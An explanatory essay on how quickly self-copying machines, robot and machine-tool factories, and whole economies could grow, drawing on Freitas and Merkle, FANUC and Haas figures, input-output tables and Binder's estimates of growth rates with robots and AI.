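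At one-fifth of its length, width and height, the 5-tonne machining centre would weigh 40 kilograms, finish 0.2 kilograms an hour and process its own mass in 200 hours, just over a week. Together, 125 of these machines would weigh 5 tonnes and finish 25 kilograms an hour, five times as much as the original.

Freitas and Merkle show that the same one-third power rule applies to a factory in which small machines feed larger ones. In a design by Merkle, four half-size cubes supply parts to each full-size cube, and still smaller cubes supply the half-size ones. Adding a stage of twice the size multiplies the system's mass by eight but its output by only four, so the system takes twice as long to produce its own mass. J. Storrs Hall proved that the rule holds for any factory of this kind in which every stage is a scale model of the next. It holds because products leave through an opening whose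 area grows more slowly than the factory's mass.

The generation times of living things grow as the fourth root of mass, not the cube root. A thousandfold increase in mass makes replication 10 times slower under the cube-root rule and 5.6 times slower under the fourth-root rule. Hall found that a factory could in principle match the biological rule if its parts changed in length and width by different proportions, but cautioned that nobody knew whether engineers could design real machinery that way.

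These rules compare machines of the same design. Size explains much less across different designs, as the next table shows. The solid printers build up parts in layers. Their replication time is nominal because they don't copy themselves. The figures for the printers, the auxon, the lunar factory and the space probe come from Freitas and Merkle.

| System | Mass | Time to produce its own mass | Output per hour per tonne of equipment | Status |
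|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid printers | 200–500 kg | 1–3 months | 0.5–1.4 kg | Existing machines |
| Autofac | 50 kg | 5 weeks | 1.2 kg | Proposal |
| Robot machine shop, normal size | 6.25 t | 25 weeks | 0.24 kg | Proposal |
| Aluminium pot | 202 t | 91 days | 0.46 kg | Design |
| Auxon, a self-copying machine by Lackner and Wendt | 20 kg | 4.6 months | 0.30 kg | Proposal |
| NASA lunar factory | 100 t | 1 year | 0.11 kg | Proposal |
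| Freitas's self-copying space probe | 443 t | 54 years | 0.002 kg | Proposal |

The lunar factory comes from a NASA study of the early 1980s that Freitas co-edited. It would weigh 100 tonnes and copy itself in one year, so each tonne of the factory would produce one tonne a year on average, about a ninth of the rate of the illustrative machining centre. The lunar factory isn't directly comparable to the Autofac, because it would have to start with lunar soil, whereas the Autofac starts with steel castings and finished electronics.

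Freitas and Merkle also plot replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, most of them proposals, and say that the lunar factory, the space probe and the auxon lie close to the biological trend. Their formula for the trend gives about ten years for a 100-tonne replicator, ten times the figure for the lunar factory, and a year and a half for a 50-kilogram one, about fifteen times the figure for the Autofac. A tenfold gap is the difference between doubling in one year and doubling in ten, but it looks small on a chart that covers nearly 20 orders of magnitude.

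Several processes don't speed up when machines shrink. Feynman lists three:

- Electric motors become bigger in proportion to the machine they drive.
- Ovens also scale badly, although they are a small part of the shop.
- A small mass of molten steel loses heat too fast, so he guesses that a steelworks has to melt at least a cubic metre at a time. That is enough for about 100 Autofacs, and he estimates that one such works could supply 15,000 of them.

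Chemistry can also limit processing speed. Refining copper or nickel with an electric current takes about a week, even in a smaller tank, because a stronger current makes the metal grow in spikes.

Heat limits how closely small machines can be packed together. A machine a fifth of the size is faster because it uses five times as much power per kilogram. The Autofac's 3 kilowatts come to 60 watts per kilogram, compared with 12 for the same shop at normal size. A large pile of Autofacs would have to lose all its heat through its outer surface, as one big machine would.

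Precision also gets harder, because a smaller machine needs the same accuracy in proportion to its size. A fit that allows an error of 0.01 millimetres in a normal shop allows only 0.002 millimetres in a shop a fifth of the size.

Small machines can make only small parts, but Feynman suggests a way around this, which is to copy at the smallest practical size first and only then build larger machines, each generation a little bigger than the last. By his arithmetic, the Autofacs would weigh 50,000 tonnes in total after two years, compared with 100 tonnes for shops of normal size that started at the same time. The idea of machines building differently sized copies of themselves is older. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts a 1959 speech in which the physicist Richard Feynman imagined a remotely operated machine shop that builds a quarter-scale copy of itself. Under the cube-root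 rule, that copy would weigh a sixty-fourth as much and process its own mass four times as fast.

### What weight leaves out

A product's weight is a poor guide to how much work goes into it. An Autofac running at 3 kilowatts for five weeks uses about 180 MJ of electricity for each kilogram of the copy it makes. By Binder's figures, making a kilogram of steel takes about 13 MJ. A tonne of lathes contains about as much metal as a tonne of girders but takes far longer to make.

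A machine's weight doesn't show how long it takes to make its parts accurately. One reader asked Feynman how much accuracy each generation of Autofacs would lose, for example in making its own drill bits. He replied that toolmakers worked out how to make accurate tools with less accurate ones between about 1750 and 1840, and that each generation of Autofacs would have to apply those methods a little. The five-week estimate doesn't separately allow time for this work.

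Machines also need attention. Another reader described a former employer that had spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Its robot cells often ran for six hours or more without help, but some needed it frequently. Running for 1,000 continuous hours, as in the illustration, would require robots that can deal with every jam, worn tool and tangle of metal shavings.

A shop also cannot make everything it contains. By weight, the materials that Feynman would supply to an Autofac are 92 per cent steel, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else, including the electronics. He calls the last 2 per cent the starter pack, and it weighs about a kilogram. But a chip factory is far more complex than a machine shop, and a billion Autofacs would need a million tonnes of starter packs. One critic argued that Feynman had underestimated how much of the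 total effort goes into these parts. Making more of them out of steel would reduce the bought-in share, but it would probably slow the shop down, because manufacturers choose carbide tools and plastic casings for their lower overall cost.

Counting only assembly can make replication look very quick. Freitas and Merkle mention a LEGO robot that copied itself far faster than its size would suggest, and they attribute such differences partly to how many of its own parts a machine has to make. In industry, the more common problem is that machines make things simpler than themselves. Foresight Institute's *Scaling KSRM Design Considerations* observes that this is true of almost all robotic workcells, which are groups of machines served by a robot.

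A light component can limit how fast a product is made. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that slow a motor down and increase its turning force, limits the production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Epoch expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand. Most other components don't limit production at present. A calculation by weight would treat a kilogram of these gearboxes like a kilogram of robot casing, even though the factories that make casings can't make the gearboxes.

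## Factories that make the kind of machines they use: machine tools, robots and cars

A few factories make the same kinds of machines that they use. At the Japanese company FANUC, robots assemble robots, and at Haas Automation in California, machining centres cut parts for more machining centres. Dividing the number of machines on such a plant's floor by the number it makes in a year gives a self-production time, usually a matter of days. But this calculation omits suppliers, buildings and other kinds of machines. Including them brings the time for these companies closer to one or two years.

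### The 1981 robot factory

Between 1973 and 1976, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry supported a study of a factory that would run day and night with ten workers instead of about 750. The factory would make some 2,000 different parts, and self-reproduction was among the study's goals. Freitas and Merkle trace the idea from this study to a plant that FANUC, then called Fujitsu Fanuc, opened near Lake Yamanaka in January 1981. Robots there built other robots, and nobody was present for one or two of the three daily shifts.

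The plant cost $38 million. FANUC expected it to produce about $70 million of robots and other electronic equipment in its first year with 100 supervisors, so it would sell products worth its own cost every six and a half months. Within five years, the company wanted to reach $300 million a year with 200 people, partly by installing its own robots. Ordinary machine factories needed more than ten times as many workers for that output. But under this plan, output would double only every 2.4 years, more than four times as long as the plant would take to sell products worth its own cost.

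The plant did not meet these forecasts. Freitas and Merkle cite Toth-Fejel's account that it was an economic failure and that FANUC eventually shut it. In April 1998 the company opened a new version, where a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots, using a three-dimensional vision sensor and six force sensors to correct for parts that were slightly out of place. The lack of such sensors may help explain the earlier failure. Binder notes that because industrial arms could not see, engineers had to program every motion in advance at great cost.

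### Robots that assemble robots today

FANUC's operation is now much larger. Its company profile (FANUC, 2024) gives a monthly capacity of 7,400 robots at its headquarters and 8,000 at Tsukuba, or about 185,000 robots a year in total. Actual output can be well below capacity. In 2021, the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, put FANUC's output at around 8,000 robots a month and its capacity at 11,000.

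The Federation also says that thousands of robots work in FANUC's plants, and FANUC doesn't give a more exact number. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 9,000, the plants could make that many robots in 4 to 18 days at their 2024 capacity, or in one to five weeks at their 2021 rate of output.

These plants also make some of their own parts. FANUC stamps, machines and die-casts parts for its own motors, moulds plastic parts, and makes the steel cabinets for its robot controllers. It can make 220,000 servo motors a month. A servo motor moves a joint to an exact position and holds it there. FANUC's web page *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant of about 40,000 square metres where automatic vehicles carry work from each step to the next and a conveyor takes finished parts to the robot factory next door.

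The machining can run without people for long stretches. According to FANUC's company history, robot cells capable of 720 hours of continuous unmanned operation date from 2002. Freitas and Merkle give 72 hours for a cell that the company announced in June of that year, so one figure may be a misprint.

People still do some of the assembly. FANUC (2026) describes workers and collaborative robots (robots designed to work safely next to people) assembling the heavy units of its injection-moulding machines. The whole FANUC group employs 10,113 people, many of them in research, sales and repair.

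A count of robots also leaves out the equipment around each one. FANUC sold 329.6 billion yen of robots in the year to March 2025. If it made between 8,000 and 15,400 a month, the average robot sold for 1.8 to 3.4 million yen, or roughly $12,000 to $23,000 at 150 yen to the dollar. In the cases that Thunder Said Energy collected, putting a robot to work cost an average of $130,000, about six to eleven times as much. The difference pays for things like grippers, safety fences, conveyors and programming. AI might do the programming almost for free, but factories would still have to make the equipment.

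Yaskawa Electric, another Japanese robot maker, planned a plant of 28,000 square metres for about 20 billion yen, to start up in 2025, according to Fukuoka Prefecture's *Yaskawa Electric to Build New Factory for Robot Production*. The plant would make robots starting from the motor components and raise the group's capacity of 5,400 robots a month by half, adding 32,400 a year. At FANUC's average prices, those robots would sell for 58 to 111 billion yen, so the plant's sales would equal its cost in two to four months. Yaskawa planned to build on a site it already owned, which probably made the plant cheaper than one on empty land.

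### Machine tools that cut parts for machine tools

Haas Automation says it has 268 computer-controlled production machines, nearly 200 of which it made itself. It built more than 14,000 machines in 2014 (Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, 2015). The count of 268 is undated, but if it describes the same period, Haas takes about seven days to build as many machines as it uses.

Each new machine therefore takes 168 hours of work on an existing one, assuming all 268 run around the clock. The illustrative machining centre in the previous section was much slower, needing 1,000 hours to finish its own mass in parts. If an average Haas machine weighs 4 tonnes, each production machine processes about 24 kilograms an hour, compared with 5 in the illustration. This is probably because much of a machine tool's weight is in large castings, which a foundry makes close to their final shape. The machining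 centre only has to finish the surfaces where parts meet. The 268 machines do not include the foundry's equipment.

Haas is also far from typical. It made more than 10,000 machines in 2005, when many machine-tool companies struggled to build 100 a year, according to Thomasnet's *One Year, One Facility*. A company that had 20 machines and built 100 a year would take more than ten weeks to build another 20. Freitas and Merkle report that, in the early 2000s, the Haas machine shop ran a second shift with almost no one present, while assembly ran only one shift.

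Neither figure limits how fast Haas grows. Modern Machine Shop's *Always In The Learning Mode* (2007) reported that the company made more than 12,500 machines in 2006, so output rose by only about an eighth in the next eight years, a period that included a deep recession. Haas can replace its machine tools in a week, so demand presumably limited its growth.

The machine tools Haas uses would also be a small part of the cost of copying its factory. Haas had revenue of just over $1 billion in 2014, or about $71,000 for each machine sold. At that price, its 268 production machines would cost $19 million. If its site of about 100,000 square metres cost as much per square metre as Yaskawa's plant, building and equipping it would cost about $480 million, 25 times as much as the machine tools. This estimate is crude because it combines the cost of a Japanese plant from the 2020s with a machine price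 based on a Californian company's 2014 revenue. But even if the site cost only a third as much, the machine tools would make up only about an eighth of the total.

### Correcting for suppliers and missing equipment

The count of machines needs two corrections, one to add the uncounted equipment that the plant uses and one to remove the work that suppliers did. FANUC's accounts make it possible to estimate both.

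If FANUC has 5,000 robots in its own factories, it could replace them in ten days at a rate of 15,400 a month. At its average prices, those robots are worth 9 to 17 billion yen. FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) gives the book value of its key equipment as 389 billion yen, so the robots make up only 2 to 4 per cent. FANUC also makes some of the other equipment, including small machining centres and injection-moulding machines, but it doesn't sell presses or factory halls. Dividing the book value of all the equipment by the company's total annual sales of 797 billion yen gives six months instead of ten days.

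Those sales still include the work of suppliers. FANUC buys parts from other companies, and its list of factories includes none for steel, magnets or chips. The bought-in share is the suppliers' part of a product's value. Dividing the equipment by value added instead of sales, as in the first section, excludes the suppliers' part. The share the company adds itself, called *h* below, is 1 minus the bought-in share.

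FANUC's value added is roughly its profit before depreciation, which was 205 billion yen, plus its wages. If each employee costs 10 million yen a year, wages are about 101 billion yen. Value added is then 306 billion yen, *h* is 38 per cent, and the self-production time is 15 months. The cost per employee is an assumption, but any figure from 7 to 13 million yen gives a self-production time between 14 and 17 months.

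Fifteen months is probably too short. Book value is the original price minus depreciation, so it understates what new plants would cost. FANUC's capital spending over the ten years to March 2025 came to 722 billion yen. If most of what it bought is still in use, that total is closer to the replacement cost, and using it gives 2.4 years. FANUC also keeps a fifth of its sales as operating profit. Part of that profit comes from its designs and strong market position, and a second set of factories would not double that part. Leaving out half of the operating profit lengthens the 15 months to 21. Factories running at full capacity, however, would take less time.

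Dividing by *h* also assumes that suppliers need as much equipment as FANUC for each yen of value they add. If they need more, the time for the whole chain is a weighted average, as in the earlier example with mining and power. If FANUC takes 15 months and its suppliers take three years, the whole chain takes 2.3 years. The three years is illustrative, but suppliers could easily be slower than a robot maker, because steelworks, chip factories and power stations need a great deal of capital for what they produce.

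The counts from FANUC and Haas are therefore good evidence that final assembly and the machining of parts are fast. A small stock of robots and machine tools can make a large number of products, so these steps are unlikely to hold back a growing industry for long. The counts leave out the equipment in the foundries, magnet makers and chip factories that supply these steps, so they are no evidence of how fast those suppliers are. A company could also shorten its count without becoming any faster. If FANUC bought its machined parts instead of making them, for example, it would need fewer robots and machine tools to make the same number of robots.

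### Car plants as a model for robot plants

Car plants don't make anything they use, apart from an occasional van, so no count of machines is possible. They are relevant because they show what it takes to make a complicated machine in very large numbers. Binder expects building robots to become an industry comparable to building cars, since humanoid robots and cars are both made from metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. The expected prices are also similar. Both products need presses, casting machines, machining lines and a long final assembly line fed by hundreds of suppliers.

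Suppose, for illustration, that a plant costs $2 billion and makes 250,000 cars a year that sell for $30,000 each. Its sales are $7.5 billion a year, so they equal its cost in about three months. If each car weighs 1.5 tonnes and the plant's equipment weighs 40,000 tonnes, the plant makes cars equal in weight to its equipment in under six weeks. But a plant like this buys engines or batteries, seats, electronics, tyres and sheet steel from suppliers. If it adds 20 per cent of each car's value, it takes 16 months to add value equal to its cost. If a quarter of each car's mass passes through its own presses and body shop, it takes about five months to process a mass equal to that of its equipment.

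The next table applies the same corrections to each plant. For the three plants with no known bought-in share, it uses FANUC's *h* of 38 per cent.

| Plant | Cost of plant | Sales a year | Cost divided by sales | Cost divided by value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC's 1981 factory, as forecast | $38 million | $70 million | 6.5 months | 17 months |
| Yaskawa's planned factory | 20 billion yen | 58–111 billion yen | 2–4 months | 6–11 months |
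| All of FANUC, year to March 2025 | 389 billion yen | 797 billion yen | 6 months | 15 months |
| Haas, 2014 | about $480 million (estimate) | $1 billion | 6 months | 15 months |
| Car plant (illustrative) | $2 billion | $7.5 billion | 3 months | 16 months |

The similar results in the last column are weak evidence of a general rule. Three of the results share a borrowed figure, one is calculated from round numbers, and the cost of the Haas site is based on Yaskawa's. FANUC has the best data. Yaskawa's plant is the quickest, probably because it extends an existing site.

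Cars are a less good model for automation. Freitas and Merkle quote a 1980 statement by Nissan that automated machines did 96 per cent of the body assembly at its Zama plant. Robots that repeat a motion are suited to welding car bodies because the steel panels are stiff and always arrive in the same position. But when Freitas and Merkle wrote in 2004, workers still assembled electrical and mechanical parts together largely by hand, for example when threading bundles of wires through a frame. They also describe most robotic assembly as specific to one product, so engineers have to develop and debug each new line. A humanoid robot has wiring running through every limb, so assembling it is closer to fitting out a car's interior than to welding its body. This would make humanoid assembly slow to automate until AI could do human work, which in principle would solve the problem.

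A converted car plant's output is also uncertain, because a humanoid is much lighter than a car but has many more precise joints. If a humanoid weighs 60 kilograms, matching the plant's 375,000 tonnes of cars a year would mean making more than six million robots. Matching the value of the cars instead, at $30,000 per robot, would mean making 250,000, the same as the number of cars. The lower figure is a better guide, because joints and wiring take more work than metal does.

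### How many humanoid robots factories can make

Epoch AI estimates that the supply of precision gearboxes would allow 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times current output, which implies that companies now make around 17,000. Even at 250,000 a year, one converted car plant would make about 15 times as many as that, and two would use up the whole supply of gearboxes. In September 2025, the International Federation of Robotics reported in *World Robotics 2025* that few commercial deployments of humanoids had been announced, and it considered a true multipurpose humanoid still far off.

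Announced factory capacity is a poor guide to how many robots companies will ship. Even FANUC, which has customers all over the world, used less than three-quarters of its capacity in 2021. A new company that announces a factory for 10,000 humanoids a year may ship only a small fraction of that until it has orders and suppliers. Capacity also takes time to add, even for an established maker. FANUC's robots can replace themselves in days, but its capacity doubled only about every five years, growing from 6,000 robots a month in 2017, according to Canadian Plastics' *Fanuc marks production of 500,000th robot*, to 15,400 in 2024.

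Robot output depends on the supply of parts such as motors. FANUC can make 2.6 million servo motors a year. A typical industrial arm has six joints, so that would be enough for about 440,000 arms if none of the motors went into machine tools. A humanoid with 30 powered joints would need five times as many motors, so the same capacity would supply only 88,000 humanoids. Humanoids use smaller motors than most of FANUC's, which would be easier to make, but each joint also needs other parts, including gearboxes, bearings and position sensors.

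Binder expects these industries to expand very quickly once AI can control the robots. In his model of the transition, which tracks 71 sectors of the US economy, robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Going from 17,000 a year to ten million takes about nine doublings. If that took four years, production would double every five months, more than twice as fast as the one-year doubling time he estimates for the whole economy in the long run.

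The model can produce this because robot makers start out tiny and can draw on a much larger industrial base by outbidding other buyers for machine tools and taking over existing factories. As a small example of the available slack, FANUC had unused capacity for 3,000 robots a month in 2021. The early growth of robot production would therefore mostly measure how quickly existing industry can change what it makes.

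## The fastest rate at which all industries can grow together

The estimate for FANUC depended on a guess about how much equipment its suppliers need. An input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other, replaces that guess with data. It covers the steelworks that supply a robot maker, the power stations that supply the steelworks, and the turbine factories that supply the power stations. Combining the table with figures for each industry's equipment gives the *maximum growth rate*, the fastest steady rate at which all industries can expand together if all output goes back into production. Binder estimates this rate at 0.61 a year for the United States with plants running as they do now, so every industry would double in just under 14 months.

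### What an input-output table records

Each column of the table lists one industry's purchases. If machinery makers sell $100 billion of machinery a year and buy $20 billion of metal to make it, each dollar of machinery requires 20 cents of metal. The metal industry has its own column, so its purchases can be traced in the same way, as can those of every supplier further back. Suppose, for simplicity, that every industry spends 50 cents on purchases for each dollar it sells. A dollar of machinery then requires 50 cents of output from direct suppliers, 25 cents from their suppliers, and so on. These amounts add up to $1, so industry as a whole produces $2 of goods for each $1 machine, including the machine itself. In a real table, every industry has different purchases, and the total for the whole chain can be calculated in one step with matrix algebra.

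The economist Wassily Leontief began the first table of this kind for the United States in 1932, soon after he arrived at Harvard. *Leontief–BLS Partnership* (2001), an article in the US government's *Monthly Labor Review*, compares it to the *tableau économique* that François Quesnay used in the 18th century to analyse how changes such as more spending on luxuries would affect the French economy. Harvard was sceptical and gave Leontief $1,500 for a research assistant on condition that he report his failure in writing at the end of the year, according to a colleague's account in Bjerkholt (2016), *Wassily Leontief and the discovery of the input-output approach*. He started from the 1919 census, but most of the work was finding other data and estimating what was missing. By June 1933 he had covered 16 groups of industries, and he published the table in 1936. The Bureau of Economic Analysis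 now uses input-output accounts to link the main US economic statistics.

Total sales count the same steel several times, but an input-output table can include the repeated sales because it lists them separately from final output. Leontief gave an example in a 1925 article, reprinted in *Essays in Economics* (1977). Raw materials worth 2 units pass through three stages of production, which add 1, 4 and 5 units of value. The stages sell goods worth 3, 7 and 12 units, a total of 22, but only 12 units leave the chain. In an input-output table, the 3 and the 7 appear as sales between industries and the 12 as final output. Leontief thought the larger total was useful despite the double counting because it shows how industries depend on each other.

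### Von Neumann's growing economy

Leontief's first table covered one year's purchases and did not include growth. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1945) asked how fast an economy could expand if all its goods were made from one another. He had presented the paper at Princeton in 1932 and published it in German in 1938.

Von Neumann's model is a list of goods and a list of production processes. Each process lasts one period, uses up fixed amounts of some goods and produces fixed amounts of others. The model accounts for wear by treating a machine as a different good after each period, so a new lathe goes into a process and a one-period-old lathe comes out. Von Neumann assumed that doubling all the inputs of a process doubles its output, and that labour and natural resources are available without limit. Workers consume only the necessities of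 life, which the model counts as an input like coal or iron. All other output goes back into production.

The calculation compares how much of each good a mix of processes makes with how much it uses up. Suppose a mix makes 50 per cent more steel than it uses but only 10 per cent more machines. The economy can then expand by only 10 per cent per period, because the machines run out first. Moving some effort from steel to machines raises the lower figure, and the best mix makes the lowest figure across all goods as high as possible. Von Neumann proved that a best mix always exists. There may be several, but they all give the same growth rate, which depends only on the processes available.

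He also showed that the interest rate in such an economy equals its growth rate. Owners in a fast-growing economy would therefore avoid the long-lived equipment that low interest rates favour today.

Unlimited labour is realistic only with full automation, when the cost of building and running robots replaces the cost of workers' food and housing.

### The balance between making and using

In an economy growing steadily at its maximum rate, each industry's output has three uses: materials for other industries, replacements for worn-out equipment, and new equipment. In symbols,

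*x = Ax + Dx + gKx*

Here *x* is a list of every industry's annual output, and *g* is the growth rate. *A* is the input-output table, which gives purchases of materials per dollar of output. *D* is the replacements needed each year and *K* is the stock of equipment and buildings, both per dollar of annual output. The equation has no term for consumption because we assume everything is reinvested.

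With a single industry, the equation gives *g* = (1 − *A* − *D*) / *K*. This is the earlier rule *g = a − d*, since 1 − *A* is value added per dollar of sales, dividing it by *K* gives *a*, and *D* / *K* is the rate of wear. With many industries, the equation rearranges to

*Mx = x / g*, where *M* = (*I − A − D*)⁻¹*K*

and *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. Each entry of *M* is the total output of one industry needed to build the capital behind a dollar of another industry's annual output, including what the suppliers use along the way.

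Multiplying *M* by most lists of outputs changes the proportions between industries. For one list, the proportions stay the same because every figure is multiplied by the same number, called an eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue of *M* is the time, in years, that all the industries together take to produce their own capital. The maximum growth rate is 1 divided by this time, and the corresponding list gives the mix of industries that can sustain it.

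Leontief used a similar equation in his 1970 essay "The Dynamic Inverse", but added final buyers and assumed that new equipment starts work the year after it is made. Using data on 52 US industries from 1947 and 1958, he calculated how much extra output each industry would need in earlier years to deliver an extra $1 million of machinery to final buyers in a given year. Metals output would have to start rising significantly about eight years before delivery, and rubber and plastics output only about three years before. The extra output needed is smaller in earlier years, and eventually shrinks at a rate that depends on how fast the economy can grow. If the economy could at most double every year, the extra output would eventually halve with each earlier year.

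The equation assumes that every industry always uses all its equipment. Leontief pointed out that it can give negative requirements, because when an industry's output falls, the equation treats its spare machines as if they could be turned back into the goods used to make them. Steady growth avoids this problem because no industry shrinks, but the problem could still arise if an economy had to change its mix of industries quickly.

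### An example with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel. The figures in this table are illustrative and form the matrix *M*.

| Needed to add $1 of annual output | In machine-making | In steelmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | $0.08 | $0.50 |
| Steel | $1.00 | $0.05 |

If steel were free, machine makers could grow at 1 / 0.08, or 12.5 a year, and double in about 20 days. If machines were free, steelmakers could grow at 1 / 0.05, or 20 a year, and double in about 13 days. But each industry needs a lot of the other's product. The largest eigenvalue is

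½ × (0.08 + 0.05 + √((0.08 − 0.05)² + 4 × 0.5 × 1.0)) = 0.772 years

The maximum growth rate is therefore 1.29 a year, and the economy doubles in 6.4 months.

To grow at this rate, the economy has to make $72 of machines for every $100 of steel. Machine-making capacity then grows by $93.50 a year, which takes $7.50 of machines and $93.50 of steel. Steelmaking capacity grows by $129.50 a year, which takes about $64.70 of machines and $6.50 of steel. Together, these use the $72 of machines and $100 of steel. About 90% of the machines go to steelmakers, and an even larger share of the steel goes to machine makers.

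That is why each industry's need for its own product has little effect on the growth rate. If neither industry needed any of its own product, the rate would rise only from 1.29 to 1.41. Halving the steel needed to make machines would raise it to 1.77.

When labour becomes free, prices change, which can move the ratio of capital to output up or down. The example also shows why this method avoids that problem. Suppose the price of machines halves. Steelmakers then need $0.25 of machines instead of $0.50 for each dollar of new capacity. A dollar now buys twice as many machines, so adding a dollar of annual machine output takes $2.00 of steel instead of $1.00. The product of the two figures is still 0.5, so the growth rate does not change. Relative prices cancel as long as each industry makes one kind of good.

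### Growth rates for the United States

Binder applies this method in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses the 2017 US input-output tables, which cover 398 industries, each making its own type of product. For the equipment, he divides official figures for each industry's capital among about 60 types of asset, from cars to warehouses, and matches each type to the industry that makes it.

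He assigns the $7.1 trillion of public infrastructure in his total to the industries that use it. He divides $4.9 trillion of highways among industries by how much transport they buy, and $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems by how much they spend on utilities. He adds the other $0.7 trillion, which is publicly owned power systems, to the utilities.

The table below gives the resulting annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets. The free-labour column assumes that robots and computers cost nothing.

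| How plants run | Free labour | With robots and computing | Robots and computing at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| At full production within existing shifts | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Around the clock, as in an emergency | 0.85 (0.82 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
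| 168 hours a week without any stops | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

All these rates are modelled on the assumption that new equipment starts work immediately and people consume nothing. Delays and consumption would both lower the rates. If machines wore out in proportion to their output, the rate would fall by about 0.025 in an emergency and 0.09 at 168 hours a week.

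Binder's rate for present running, 0.61, is higher than the 0.41 implied by US manufacturing's ratio of capital to value added with 7 per cent wear, even though he includes suppliers. One probable reason is that the fastest-growing mix contains more construction and machinery, which need relatively little equipment for each dollar of output. Another is that he leaves out intangible capital such as software and research.

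He expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between emergency running and 168 hours a week. Halfway between the two, the growth rate with robots and computing is about 1.0 a year, and the doubling time is about eight months. Robots could shorten some of the stops for tool changes and cooling that account for the difference between the two levels, but nobody has measured by how much across all industries.

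### What robots and computing cost

To include robots, Binder adds a robot industry to the table. Its purchases are a blend of those of machinery makers (40 per cent), electronics firms (30 per cent), carmakers (20 per cent) and electrical equipment makers (10 per cent), and its factories resemble car factories. At his central price of $30,000, a robot does the work of about four full-time employees, each costing $70,000 a year. This gives his figure of about 10 cents of robot per dollar of annual wages.

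Binder also adds a data-centre industry that rents out computing. A server with eight AI processors costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Binder estimates that it can replace 130 workers, which works out to 5 cents of capital per dollar of annual wages replaced. He bases the 130 on the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that a quadrillion (10¹⁵) calculations a second is probably enough to match a human brain.

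At these costs, robots and computing lower the maximum growth rate by 7 to 9 per cent, depending on how hard plants run. Most of the capital is still in ordinary factories, machines and buildings, which the economy would need even if labour cost nothing.

The tenfold case is less extreme than it sounds for robots, because its price of $300,000 is about what a humanoid costs today. Mass production would have to cut that price by about 90% to reach the central case.

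The figures in the table follow a rough rule. With emergency running, industry takes about 1.2 years to produce its own capital (1 / *g*) if labour is free, and about 0.1 years longer for each multiple of the central cost of robots and computing. At three times the central cost, the growth rate would be about 0.68 per year and the doubling time about a year.

The cost of computing is more uncertain than the cost of robots. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so the upper end could be a hundred times the central figure, far beyond the tenfold case. If robots and computing both cost a hundred times as much, the rough rule would give a doubling time of nearly eight years. If only computing did, growth would slow less. In reply to a comment, Binder accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, but he expected this not to last because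 the cost of running AI systems keeps falling.

### The fastest-growing mix of industries

The calculation also gives the mix of industries that can sustain the maximum rate. That mix is very different from today's, as the next table shows for the central costs of robots and computing.

| Industry | Share of output today | Share at maximum growth | Increase in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4.1 times |
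| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16 times |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 times |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6.4 times |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 5.8 times |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3.4 times |
| Robots | almost none | 1.4% | – |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% | – |

The first six industries make up about a tenth of output today and more than three-fifths at maximum growth. Binder warns that these shares use current prices, which would shift as the economy changed, so the size of the increase is more informative than the shares themselves. Robots would be a small industry even if they did all the physical work, because each one replaces several workers and costs much less than the plant it operates.

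Economists call the path of fastest growth a turnpike, because the best long-term plan is usually to get onto it early and stay on it most of the way. Reaching it from today's mix of industries would take several years.

### Results for 18 countries

The US could be unusual, so Binder repeats the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He uses international tables that divide each economy into 45 industries, and he assumes free labour and current utilisation. After he excludes two outliers, the mean growth rate is 0.54 a year, a doubling in 1.3 years. Rates in the other 16 countries range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with Japan at 0.50 and the United States at 0.54.

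The mean excludes Ireland (1.14) and the United Kingdom (0.92). Multinational companies report profits in Ireland that they earned elsewhere, which inflates Irish output relative to the factories there. Binder attributes the British figure to a problem in the capital data. Including both countries would raise the mean only to 0.60, so the result doesn't depend on excluding them.

The similar figures show that the US result is not a quirk of American data. They are weaker evidence that the method is right, because any mistake in it would affect every country. They also don't show which countries could build machines fastest today, because the calculation measures how much capital a country's industries use per dollar of output and assumes that the country could expand its own machine-building as much as growth required. Greece ranks slightly ahead of Japan and well ahead of Germany, although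 Greece makes few machine tools and Germany makes a great many.

Countries that rely on labour instead of equipment therefore appear able to grow fast when labour is treated as free. For this reason, Binder expects China to be somewhat faster than the OECD countries, but he could not find reliable Chinese data. This is a large gap in the comparison because China is the world's largest manufacturer.

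### Why an industry that replaces itself in weeks cannot grow that fast

In the last part of his series, Binder calculates each industry's payback time, which is how long the industry takes to make the amount of its own product needed, directly and through suppliers, to replace its capital. For machine tools, this includes the tools in machine-tool factories and those that steelworks and motor makers use to supply those factories. In the two-industry example, the equivalent figures are the 0.08 years for machines and the 0.05 years for steel.

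| Industry | Payback time | Highest growth rate this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 9.0 a year |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 12.6 a year |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19.1 a year |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 20.1 a year |
| Equipment for moving materials | 17 days | 21.9 a year |
| Data centres | 10 days | 35.8 a year |
| All industries together | 10 months | 1.15 a year |

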